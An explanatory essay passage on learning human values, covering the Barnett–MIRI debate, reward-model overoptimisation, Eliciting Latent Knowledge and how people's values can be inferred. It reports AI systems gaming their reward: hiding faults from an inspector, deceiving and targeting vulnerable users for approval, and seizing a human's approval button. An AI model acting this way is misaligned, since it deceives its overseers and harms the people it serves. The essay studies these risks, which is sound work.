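These are good reasons to keep asking people, but they cast doubt on a particular system's forecasts, not on a full predictor, which is accurate by definition. The claim that people are the source of information about their values is also compatible with Charlie's proposal, because a forecast of what people would say still gets its authority from them. The requirement that somebody would endorse an action under the best conditions is easy to meet, since the resident would endorse closing the bridge after hearing the talks in one order and keeping it after hearing them in the other. For the systems people actually use, though, Bridgers's question comes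 up whenever a system acts on a forecast of someone's approval without asking them.

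## What happens when a system acts on predicted approval

A system that acts on predicted approval needs a way to predict which outcomes people would approve of. In his 2023 post, Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to providing one. Users could describe an outcome and ask whether it was good, and he thought GPT-4's answers were nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He expected later models, which would also handle images and sound, to work as an adequate "human value function" for another system to maximise.

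Barnett distinguished having a value function from understanding human values. A system could understand them and still lie about them or stay silent, whereas a value function has to give usable answers when someone consults it. He concluded that specifying what people value had turned out to be easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected, and that its researchers should become more optimistic. He did not argue that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes or that AI alignment was solved. Yudkowsky and two of his MIRI colleagues, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, disagreed. The argument went on for years, partly because they and Barnett were often arguing about different things.

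### What MIRI expected to be hard

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". The hard part, he said, was making a superintelligence want what people want. In May 2024 he added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay that people had been citing against him. The essay describes a device that grants wishes too literally. Someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a building, and the device throws her out of it. According to the preface, the essay is about how complicated human values are and how much a machine's preferences must therefore contain, not about what a machine could learn to predict.

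Barnett answered that he was talking about the problem of specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. He said this was separate from understanding people, and that he had never accused MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand them. He quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares described Mickey Mouse telling a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom flooding the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI.

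One of MIRI's technical agendas supports both Barnett and Yudkowsky. It describes people's intentions as too vague and context-dependent to write out in full for a machine, which is close to the problem Barnett had in mind. But it also warns that a system clever enough to work out its intended goals would not necessarily pursue them. MIRI probably did expect specification to be hard, as Barnett says, but Yudkowsky is probably right that it was not his main worry.

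The forum post *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) takes a view like Barnett's. It argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which nobody could do ten years earlier, and calls this a paradigm shift. Even if that is right, conveying a preference in conversation is easier than getting a machine to pursue it safely when nobody is checking.

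### Whether ordinary judgment is good enough

Soares accepted that GPT-4 could answer everyday ethical questions. For example, it would recommend calling an ambulance if a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. But he thought the hard part was finding concepts that would still be worth pursuing if a very powerful system pursued them as hard as it could. People's answers to ethical dilemmas, he argued, don't contain that information. He thought ordinary people couldn't supply these concepts directly either, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for example by designing a system to work out what humanity would want on reflection.

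Barnett thought this standard was unreasonably high. Yudkowsky's essay had described the task as capturing all the judgments that "you would make", which suggests that one person's ordinary judgment would be enough. Barnett also argued that if people can identify what is worth pursuing, models would soon be able to do it nearly as well. He asked Soares to name something models would still fail at.

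Soares predicted that a model trained only on text up to 1990 would not come up with an idea like coherent extrapolated volition, though he admitted that this tested the relevant ability only indirectly. He also said that a machine told to pursue whatever its model of a human would endorse could still go badly wrong, because subtle flaws in how the model reflects could grow into big differences in its conclusions. A small error may not matter when predicting what someone will say tomorrow, but predicting what they would endorse after years of reflection involves many more steps that could go wrong.

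Whether ordinary judgment is good enough also depends on how the system uses it. A sensible friend usually gives good advice about a plan someone already has. But if that person invented ten thousand plans and chose the one the friend rated highest, they might well end up with one the friend had misunderstood.

### Whether the system would care

Barnett thought that a value function would also make it easier to get a system to care about human values. Engineers would no longer have to instil something so complicated, because they could have the system maximise the function's output. Bensinger objected that a programmer can write a very short program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good, and that this doesn't solve any part of alignment. Another commenter replied that the person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas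 a language model built into the system would have neither problem.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody can attach a function to a machine directly, because the function has to exist physically. If it is a human pressing a button, the machine may discover that it can drug the human or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors would stay in control. He argued that evaluating work is usually easier than doing it, and that supervisors could use other AI tools.

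Bensinger also explained why he expected accurate beliefs to be easier to instil than good preferences. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, since a fault in reasoning that spoils a system's predictions in one field will probably spoil them in others. Bad preferences don't have this effect, because a system that doesn't care about people can forecast the economy just as well as one that does. Critics answered that training can also bite back, because developers can penalise bad behaviour as easily as false statements. This is true only of behaviour that developers can see and evaluate correctly.

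The two sides have not moved much closer since. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise a book by Yudkowsky and Soares for arguing that training produces alien motives that nobody can predict. They think people generally get what they train for. A child raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very likely grow up to condemn it, and they think training a neural network is more like this than like evolution. They also point out that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, is distinctly human.

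Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, that a few human-like motives in an AI would not be enough for a good outcome for people. A superintelligence might preserve humanity but alter it to be more palatable, much as conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could.

In early 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* described growing optimism among some researchers. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He said that training on human text produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was more cautious, saying that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger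 thought the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people.

Barnett and colleagues do count sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't want) among the most plausible future problems. Neither requires alien motives, because searching for high scores can be enough to lead a system to bad options.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a system scores options by predicting how much people value them, and each score *S* is the option's true value *V* plus an error *N*. *V* and *N* are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the scores and the true values is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, which would be a respectable result for a predictor of human judgments.

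If the system picks the highest-scoring of 10,000 options, that option will have a score of about 5.4 on average. But value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so we should expect half of any score to be error:

average *V* when *S* is *s* = *s* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*N*)) = *s* / 2

The chosen option is therefore worth only about 2.7. The system is unbiased, since its errors average zero over all 10,000 options, but the winner probably won partly because its error was large and positive. A town that always accepts the lowest of many bids has the same problem, since the winning builder is likely to be one who underestimated the cost.

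An option worth 2.7 is much better than a random one, which is worth 0 on average, though a perfect predictor would have found one worth about 3.9. Errors of this kind make the system overconfident, but searching more options still improves the result.

The result can get worse if a few options have very large errors. Suppose one option in 1,000 is a trick, with a score of 10 and a value of −5. The table shows how the result changes as the system searches through more options.

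| Number of options | Highest score, no tricks | Value of the chosen option, no tricks | Value of the chosen option, with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −5.0 |

When some options are tricks, the average value rises slightly and then collapses as the search grows, because a large enough search almost always finds a trick. Ordinary testing would give little warning, since researchers who checked the predictor on 100 random options would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no tricks. A predictor that agrees with people about nearly every ordinary case can therefore still be dangerous to maximise.

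The effect of a predictor's errors therefore depends on which options they favour as well as how large they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a predictor that overrates everything by the same amount. It is inaccurate but harmless, because it still ranks the options correctly. The paper also describes a harmful case from a 2026 study by Wahi, in which a system's score for matching the desired explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent after a change to a prompt. The system had started copying the desired wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

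### Over-optimising reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in reward models. Collecting enough human comparisons was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices.

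The team then optimised a language model's answers against the small models' scores. One method was to generate many answers and pick the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the small model's score went on rising. When the team picked the best of many answers, the gold score closely followed the formula

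*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally produce. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that divergence is about 2.0 for the best of 20 answers and 8.2 for the best of 10,000. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement disappears. The gold score is highest when *d* is α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. The team chose the formula using data on the best of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

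Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons helped little. Gao and colleagues also derive the halving in the selection example and note that errors like the ones in that example could not have made the gold score fall. The small models must have made another kind of error, perhaps more like the tricks.

Because the gold model was a stand-in for people, the experiment shows how a predictor trained to imitate another predictor can fail when a system optimises against it. It doesn't show how well the gold score matched what people value. If people would also have been wrong about some of the answers, the true loss could be larger.

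More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√(min{log *M*, *K*})

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence the system is allowed. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If data is the limit, doubling the improvement means multiplying log *M* by four, which would take a developer from 1,000 comparisons to about a trillion. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting *K* grow only about as fast as log *M*, since optimising harder than the data can support risks making the results worse. Their formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments. They conclude that optimising a reward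 model is much like choosing among random draws from a bell curve on the basis of noisy comparisons, so the selection example is a better guide to real systems than its simplicity suggests.

The rise and fall also appear in newer kinds of training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions by having its answers scored against written lists of criteria. Its score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its score on the training criteria climbed to 72 percent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the model's score on a separate test fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

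Better reward models can delay the fall in the gold score or perhaps prevent it. *APLOT* (2025) introduces a training method that adjusts how strongly each comparison counts. When researchers used a model trained this way to pick the best of many answers to each of 300 unfamiliar prompts, the gold score kept rising over the whole range they tested. A wider search might still have found answers that the reward model badly overrated.

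In all these experiments, optimisation exposes prediction errors. A system that predicts a score of 10 for a trick people would score at −5 is making a mistake that a full predictor would not make. But a system can also predict people's approval perfectly and still win it for something bad.

### Controlling what the judge sees

Suppose the town has a system maintain the old footbridge, and the system's goal is to get an inspector's approval at the lowest cost. The inspector works from photographs. The system could repair the cracks, but painting over them is cheaper. It correctly predicts that the inspector will approve the painted bridge, so it paints over the cracks, and the inspector approves a bridge that is still unsafe.

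Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) studied this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond still in place. The people would be satisfied, although the system may well have predicted the theft in detail. Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers people's questions using the system's knowledge.

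Such training might produce a reporter that tells the truth as far as the system knows it, or one that works out what a human would believe after seeing the camera footage and gives that as its answer. The second kind is called a human simulator. The table shows how the two reporters would answer the question "Is the bridge safe?"

| Condition of the bridge | What the photographs show | Truthful reporter | Human simulator |
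|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No cracks | Safe | Safe |
| Cracked | Cracks | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cracked | Fresh paint and no cracks | Unsafe | Safe |
| Sound | Stains that look like cracks | Safe | Unsafe |

People have to supply the correct answers for training, and they can do this reliably only when the photographs aren't misleading. Both reporters give the same answers in those cases, so training on them doesn't favour the truthful one. If the training data includes some misleading cases, the inspector will label the painted bridge "safe", and training will favour the simulator. Collecting more of the inspector's answers and predicting them more accurately would only produce a better simulator.

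Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the truthful reporter, such as penalising reporters that are too complicated. For each one, they could describe a possible system in which training would still favour the human simulator. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so truthful reporting might be easier to get from the systems that people actually build.

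A full predictor could forecast the inspector's verdict on the painted bridge and their verdict after someone scraped off the paint. It has the necessary information, so the failure comes from acting on the wrong forecast. The system could instead act on the verdict the inspector would give if they knew everything relevant, but it would then have to decide what is relevant and explain it in terms the inspector can understand. It could mislead the inspector with carefully chosen genuine photographs just as well as with paint.

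The example also shows why it matters to attribute the right value to the inspector, who cares about safety throughout and wants to approve only sound bridges. A system that understood this and aimed to help would repair the cracks even if nobody would ever find them. But the system could just as easily conclude from the verdicts alone that the inspector likes photographs of bridges without cracks.

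### Changing the judge

A system can also win approval by changing what people want. In a later exchange about Barnett's argument, a commenter quoted an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI system has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by behaving as the sponsor intended, but once it is intelligent enough, it can put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain instead. Barnett agreed that current safety methods might stop working in more intelligent systems, but still thought the good behaviour of existing models was evidence that alignment was easier than people had feared.

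Persuasion could have a similar effect without electrodes. Suppose the town's system is choosing between two plans for the footbridge and can predict exactly how a resident would rate each one out of 10, both now and once the footbridge is built.

| Plan | Rating by the resident's present preferences | Rating the resident would give afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the bridge | 8 | 8 |
| Spend a year praising modern roads, then demolish the bridge | 2 | 9 |

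A system that maximises the resident's final rating will demolish the bridge, while one that uses the resident's present preferences will restore it. Restoring it seems better here, but the same rule would also make the system ignore changes in preference that the resident would welcome. If the resident became fond of modern roads after a year of driving on them, the system would still act on their earlier love of the old bridge.

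In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically by letting a system's actions change a person's reward function. They show that methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They also compare eight definitions of aligned behaviour that allow for changing preferences, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. A system that avoided all influence would be too cautious, for example, because it could hardly teach people or recommend a book.

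Language models can learn this kind of influence when they train on people's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily have missed this. Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, or may have different weaknesses.

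*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found in experiments with real people that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so its effect extended beyond survey answers.

Persuading people without their noticing seems to be much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. When the chatbot argued openly, a single conversation moved opinions by 21 points.

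This is good evidence against the fear that any chatbot with a hidden agenda will gradually reshape its users' politics. But it covers only one policy, and users may have held firmer opinions on it than they would on a minor local issue such as a footbridge. The chatbot was also told to argue for a position, whereas a system that maximises approval could try many approaches and keep whichever worked best. If open argument works twenty times as well as covert argument, such a system would gain little by hiding what it was doing.

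Neither experiment shows whether people's values changed. Someone who comes to support a different economic policy may have learned about its effects and still care about the same things. Open argument can also give people good reasons to change their minds, and that kind of change is not a concern. One way to check whether a change is a concern is to ask people later whether they are glad the conversation persuaded them. But a system that maximises approval has an incentive to influence that answer too.

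## Evidence beyond verdicts and choices

The salad eater's evening cake could be a lapse or what they value at that hour, and their choices fit both accounts. The person's brain activity or the time they take to choose may not fit both, and a full predictor of verdicts and choices need not represent such data. An interpreter could also ask the person for reasons or which acts seem alike to them. A full predictor could already forecast those answers, but any real system has seen only a small part of what people would say, so the answers would give it new evidence.

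### Reading attitudes from mechanisms

If two accounts of a person describe different processes, observing those processes might show which account is right. Lewis gave his imaginary interpreter every physical fact about Karl, but nobody knows that much about a human brain. Engineers come much closer with AI systems, because they can inspect the whole network and run it under any conditions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes a version of Lewis's project for machines.

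The aim is to find a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Chalmers argues that finding the concepts a system uses is not enough, because a system with the concepts "kill" and "humans" active could represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a group of people as often being refused loans may believe that this happens or may have it as a goal. Chalmers's long-term challenge is "thought logging", a running record of a system's goals and judgments. The log of a chess program might show the goal of winning, 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

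To infer a system's attitudes from its internal mechanisms, researchers need a theory of what gives an inner state its content. According to many theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about. For example, a neuron that fires when an edge is in view represents an edge. According to others, a state's content depends on how the system uses it. On a simple theory of this kind, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

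Chalmers describes an experiment from 2023 that used both ideas. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, then trained a classifier, called a probe, to identify from the network's activity which pieces were on which squares. The probe could detect, for instance, a black piece on a particular square. When researchers changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece. The activity both carried information about the square and guided play, which is good evidence that it was the network's record of the board.

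Similar evidence from a brain could count against some odd readings of the footbridge resident. On the optimistic reading, the resident becomes more confident that a coin will land heads when heads would save the bridge. Researchers might find a brain state that changed with evidence about the coin and guided the resident's decisions, but stayed the same whatever was at stake. This would suggest the optimistic reading is wrong. Its defender could reply that the resident's confidence consists of this state plus another that varies with the stakes. The reply seems contrived, but to reject it we need a view about which states are beliefs.

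Values are harder to find by probing than beliefs are. The researchers could train the Othello probe because they knew where the pieces were. To train a probe for goals, they would need examples labelled with the system's real goals, which are what they are trying to discover. Chalmers acknowledges that probing has no obvious extension to goals, and that theories based on use often leave an inner state's content indeterminate. The simple theory of desire also implies that the salad eater desires cake in the evening, but it does not determine whether this desire is a value or a lapse.

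One speculative hypothesis suggests what might happen in the brain during a lapse. According to this hypothesis, the brain has no single store of what a person wants. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, learn by trial and error from basic rewards such as food. The cortex learns concepts such as health and honesty, mostly from language and culture, and the brain comes to associate some of them with reward. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, also forms habits of thought that can persist after the person stops approving of them.

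If this is right, researchers might find that the person eats cake in the evening because of trial-and-error learning, while their concept of health keeps its positive associations but doesn't influence the choice. These findings would fit the ordinary reading, that the person values health but gives in to temptation, much better than the reading that they are fully rational. They would also count against the reading that the person values nothing. But they wouldn't show that the learned concept of health is one of the person's values and the appetite for cake isn't. Someone who thinks appetites reveal people's real values could accept every finding and still conclude that this person values cake.

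### Response times and attention

Economists traditionally identified preferences with choices, but *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes a growing acceptance that preferences could mean more than choices. Response times are easy to record and give some indication of how strong people's preferences are, because people usually decide faster when they like one option much better than the other.

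Psychologists explain this with drift-diffusion models, in which evidence for the options builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple version. Let *u* be how much better one option is for the person, and let *a* be the threshold, which is higher for more cautious people. Then

P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*au*))

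average decision time = (*a*/*u*) × tanh(*au*)

The first equation is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with 2*au* as the difference between the scores. If we count a choice of the better option as 1 and a choice of the other as −1, the average choice is tanh(*au*). Dividing the average choice by the average decision time therefore gives *u*/*a*, the strength of the preference relative to the person's caution.

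In the invented example below, a resident with a threshold of 1 would rather restore the footbridge than replace it with a car park or a billboard.

| Alternative to the bridge | *u* | How often they choose the bridge | Average choice | Average decision time | Choice divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 2 | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.482 | 2.0 |
| Billboard | 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.332 | 3.0 |

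If the resident made each choice 20 times, they would probably pick the bridge every time, so their choices would not show which alternative they disliked more. But they would take about 45 percent longer, on average, to reject the car park than the other alternative. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times made preference learning significantly faster. Response times helped mainly when preferences were strong and choices hardly varied. *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) apply the same idea to training reward models.

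Response times can also replace an assumption that economists otherwise have to make about noise in people's choices. People often choose differently when they face the same options again, and economists usually treat this variation as noise around a stable preference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) restates the known result that, without assumptions about the noise, how often someone chooses each option reveals nothing about which one they prefer on average.

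In their example, someone whose attitude to risk varies chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a one in 20 chance of paying 20. This person takes the payment 60 percent of the time. When they do, the lottery seems worse by at most 0.83 units of utility, but when they choose the lottery, it can seem better by as much as 2.31. On average, the lottery is worth about 0.05 units more to them than the payment, even though they usually take the payment.

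Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people choose faster when they feel a larger difference between the options at that moment. They count the choices made within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every time limit. If people choose one option at least as often as the other within every limit, they prefer it on average, whatever the noise is like. In the lottery example, neither option passes this test, because the fastest choices are all for the lottery but most choices overall are for the sure payment. The test is therefore inconclusive about the person's average preference, but it doesn't give a wrong answer.

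In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani applied a related method to two datasets in which people had faced the same risky choices repeatedly. If someone chooses A over C quickly but B over C slowly, then after adjusting for how often they make each choice, the method infers that they prefer A to B. It correctly predicted 76 percent of new choices in one dataset and 72 percent in the other, while the best standard methods predicted at most 60 and 59 percent. The method assumes that the noise is symmetrical, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers added a stronger assumption to predict how often people would choose each option.

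These are large improvements in predicting choices, but they do not show whether a choice was a mistake. Someone who reaches for the cake at once may want it very much or be acting out of habit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses complicate the link between speed and preference. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) also uses attention, though people may look longer at something because it confuses them. If we count the timing of choices as behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too, because any reward function, paired with a suitable planner, can produce any pattern of delays.

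### Asking for reasons

Asking people why they chose something is often quicker than inferring it from their hesitations. LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary, though not sufficient, for robust value alignment.

LaCroix's main argument treats alignment as a principal–agent problem, which can arise whenever one party appoints another to act on its behalf. In the standard economic model, an employer who knows everything the employee knows can write a contract that makes the employee do exactly what the employer wants, even if their aims conflict. But shared aims don't guarantee success. If one player thinks of a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, they want the same thing but will usually fail unless they can communicate. LaCroix concludes that the basic problem is a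 lack of shared information, and that people need language to share complicated information because combining words lets them be as specific as they like.

The number game is the more convincing half of this argument. LaCroix concedes that the contract model is an idealisation, and a contract is little use if nobody can hold the machine to it. The argument doesn't quite show that communication is necessary, because a full predictor would already know which number the player would name if asked. But real systems are not full predictors, and for them LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, is hard to dispute. Behaviour is ambiguous, and someone's values may change while a system is still collecting examples of their behaviour. LaCroix doubted in 2024 that language models had the required linguistic abilities, but allowed that a purely functional understanding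 of language might be enough for some problems. Current models can ask someone why they object to a plan and follow up on the answer.

Suppose a system asks the footbridge resident why they object to the closure, and they say that their grandparents built the bridge. The system can test this reason by asking how they would feel if records showed that another family had built it. If they would object just as strongly, they probably have another reason too. The system can also offer its own interpretation, perhaps that the resident wants a memorial to their family, and let them correct it. They may reply that they don't care about memorials and just like to stand where their grandmother used to stand. Conversation has an advantage over fitting equations to choices here, because a person can suggest a motive that wasn't on the system's list. But people can also be sincerely wrong about their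 motives. The resident may have objected to the closure long before they heard who built the bridge, and forgotten this.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces moral graph elicitation, a method based on such conversations. The paper describes values in terms of what people pay attention to when they choose. Someone looking for a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough. Intimacy counts as a value if the person considers paying attention to it part of living well. Opening hours don't count, because they matter only as a means.

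The team recruited 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed them. If they began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it could ask about choices they had made, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It summarised their answers on a "values card", which they could edit until they were satisfied.

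The cards can distinguish people who use the same word for different things. Of two cards about honesty, one lists doubts about the evidence for a claim, while the other lists bodily sensations that show whether the speaker fully endorses what they are saying. GPT-4 also wrote stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. The majority's judgments connected the cards into a "moral graph" of 85 values.

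Of the participants, 97 percent arrived at a card, 89.1 percent felt well represented by the process, and 89 percent thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. The team also showed people cards from their own question and from the other two, and asked which values would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected 38.2 percent of the cards from their own question and 38.3 percent of the others. This suggests that the cards apply beyond the question that prompted them, although the team had favoured cards with themes similar to the participant's own value.

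All these figures measure approval, and people might approve of a flattering card as readily as an accurate one. Klingefjord and colleagues also warn that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people's judgments about wisdom.

### Which acts seem alike

To apply someone's reasons to a new case, a system needs information about which cases that person considers similar. A resident who compares demolishing the footbridge to felling an old oak probably cares about the footbridge's age or beauty, while one who compares it to cancelling a bus route probably cares about getting to work. Wynn and colleagues' 2024 experiment showed that programs can learn values more safely when their similarity judgments are close to people's.

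However, similarity judgments do not show what a person is for or against. Suppose a kind person rates three acts at 4, 3 and −4, and a cruel person rates them at −4, −3 and 4. The gaps between the ratings are 1, 7 and 8 for both people. If they judge similarity by these gaps, they will make the same similarity judgments. So Wynn and colleagues' programs still needed human ratings to learn which actions to choose.

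People's sense of what is alike can also change for poor reasons. If the speculative hypothesis about the brain is right, concepts that people often encounter together become more closely linked, and feelings about one spread to the other. A campaign that kept mentioning footbridges alongside muggings could then turn the resident against the bridge without giving them any reason to want it closed.

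### Deciding what counts as valuing

Using any of this evidence requires a rule about which inner states or stated reasons count as valuing. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define someone's preference as the average difference they feel between two options, so by their rule the person in the lottery example prefers the lottery. Someone else might say that people prefer whichever option they want more often, in which case this person prefers the sure payment. Klingefjord and colleagues' rule is based on the person's idea of living well, and it excludes "Abortion is murder" as a value, even if the participant would insist that it is one.

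Such a rule could be an ordinary scientific hypothesis. The first people to make thermometers had no other measure of temperature to check them against. Scientists came to trust thermometers because different designs agreed and the readings fitted into successful theories. They could come to trust a rule about values in a similar way if the brain states it identified also explained people's choices, hesitations and regrets. Chalmers says that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of what gives mental states their content, but he expects AI systems to be a great testing ground for such theories.

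Research of this kind might well find more than one state that deserves to be called a value. Chalmers thinks that words such as "belief" and "desire" each cover several notions, and that disputes about which one is the real thing are at least partly verbal. The same is probably true of "value". The salad eater may have one state that leads them to eat cake and another that makes them regret it at breakfast, and scientists could describe exactly what each does. A psychologist who only wants to explain the person's behaviour can call either state a value, or both. A helper has to decide which one to serve, and the rule it uses to decide is a normative assumption. If it chooses badly, it will treat the person badly even if all its predictions are correct.

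Armstrong and Mindermann's observer saw only behaviour. Evidence from the brain could show that a particular planner and reward function don't describe how the person actually makes decisions. But someone must still decide which part of the real mechanism to treat as the reward function.

This decision often makes no practical difference, since any sensible rule implies that the residents don't want to be on the bridge when it collapses. Where the rules give different answers, there is a good moral case for letting people say which of their motives they stand behind, because it is their life. The case is weaker for someone like the person in Sen's example, who has learned through misfortune to want very little. They might sincerely approve a values card that leaves out most of what they would have wanted in a better life.

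## Whether understanding is more than prediction

Suppose the helper has decided which of the salad eater's motives count as values, and a system predicts everything the eater will say and do. Philosophers still disagree about whether the system understands the eater. Some think the right kind of prediction is enough, while others think a system could predict perfectly and understand nothing.

### Predicting by attributing beliefs and desires

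Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends a theory on which being predictable in a certain way is nearly all there is to having a mind. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. Its beliefs are the ones that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

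If Dennett is right, there is no hidden fact about the footbridge resident's values beyond the success of such interpretations. The resident cares about injuries if supposing that they do gives us the best predictions.

An accurate predictor might still not understand people. Dennett imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement without thinking of people as agents. They know exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move to order 500 shares of General Motors. But many other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern. An ordinary person who overhears someone on the phone discussing the boss coming home to dinner and asking for wine can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. To make the same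 prediction, the Martians have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way.

A verdict predictor could be in the Martians' position. It might correctly predict that the resident will tick "oppose" on a ballot, sign a petition and complain to a councillor, but treat these as three unrelated facts. A system that predicted all three by attributing to the resident a wish to keep the bridge would have found Dennett's pattern. It would probably also need much less evidence and could predict forms of protest that nobody in the town had tried.

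Dennett's theory also gives a reason to reject absurd readings that predict only what we already know. If we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we will always be right that it stays put, but we knew that already and invented the belief and the desire to fit. The fully rational reading of the salad eater has the same fault, because its reward function gives a point for whatever we already know the person does. The ordinary reading, that this person values health but gives in to cake, is more useful because it lets us make a sensible guess about how often they would use a gym membership.

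Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. Dennett's method relies on normative assumptions, since he tells interpreters to begin with the desires a creature ought to have, such as survival, food and comfort, and to attribute harmful or bizarre ones only if there is a special explanation. He also accepts that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe and want, and two interpretations may predict their behavior about equally well. The salad eater could be such a case.

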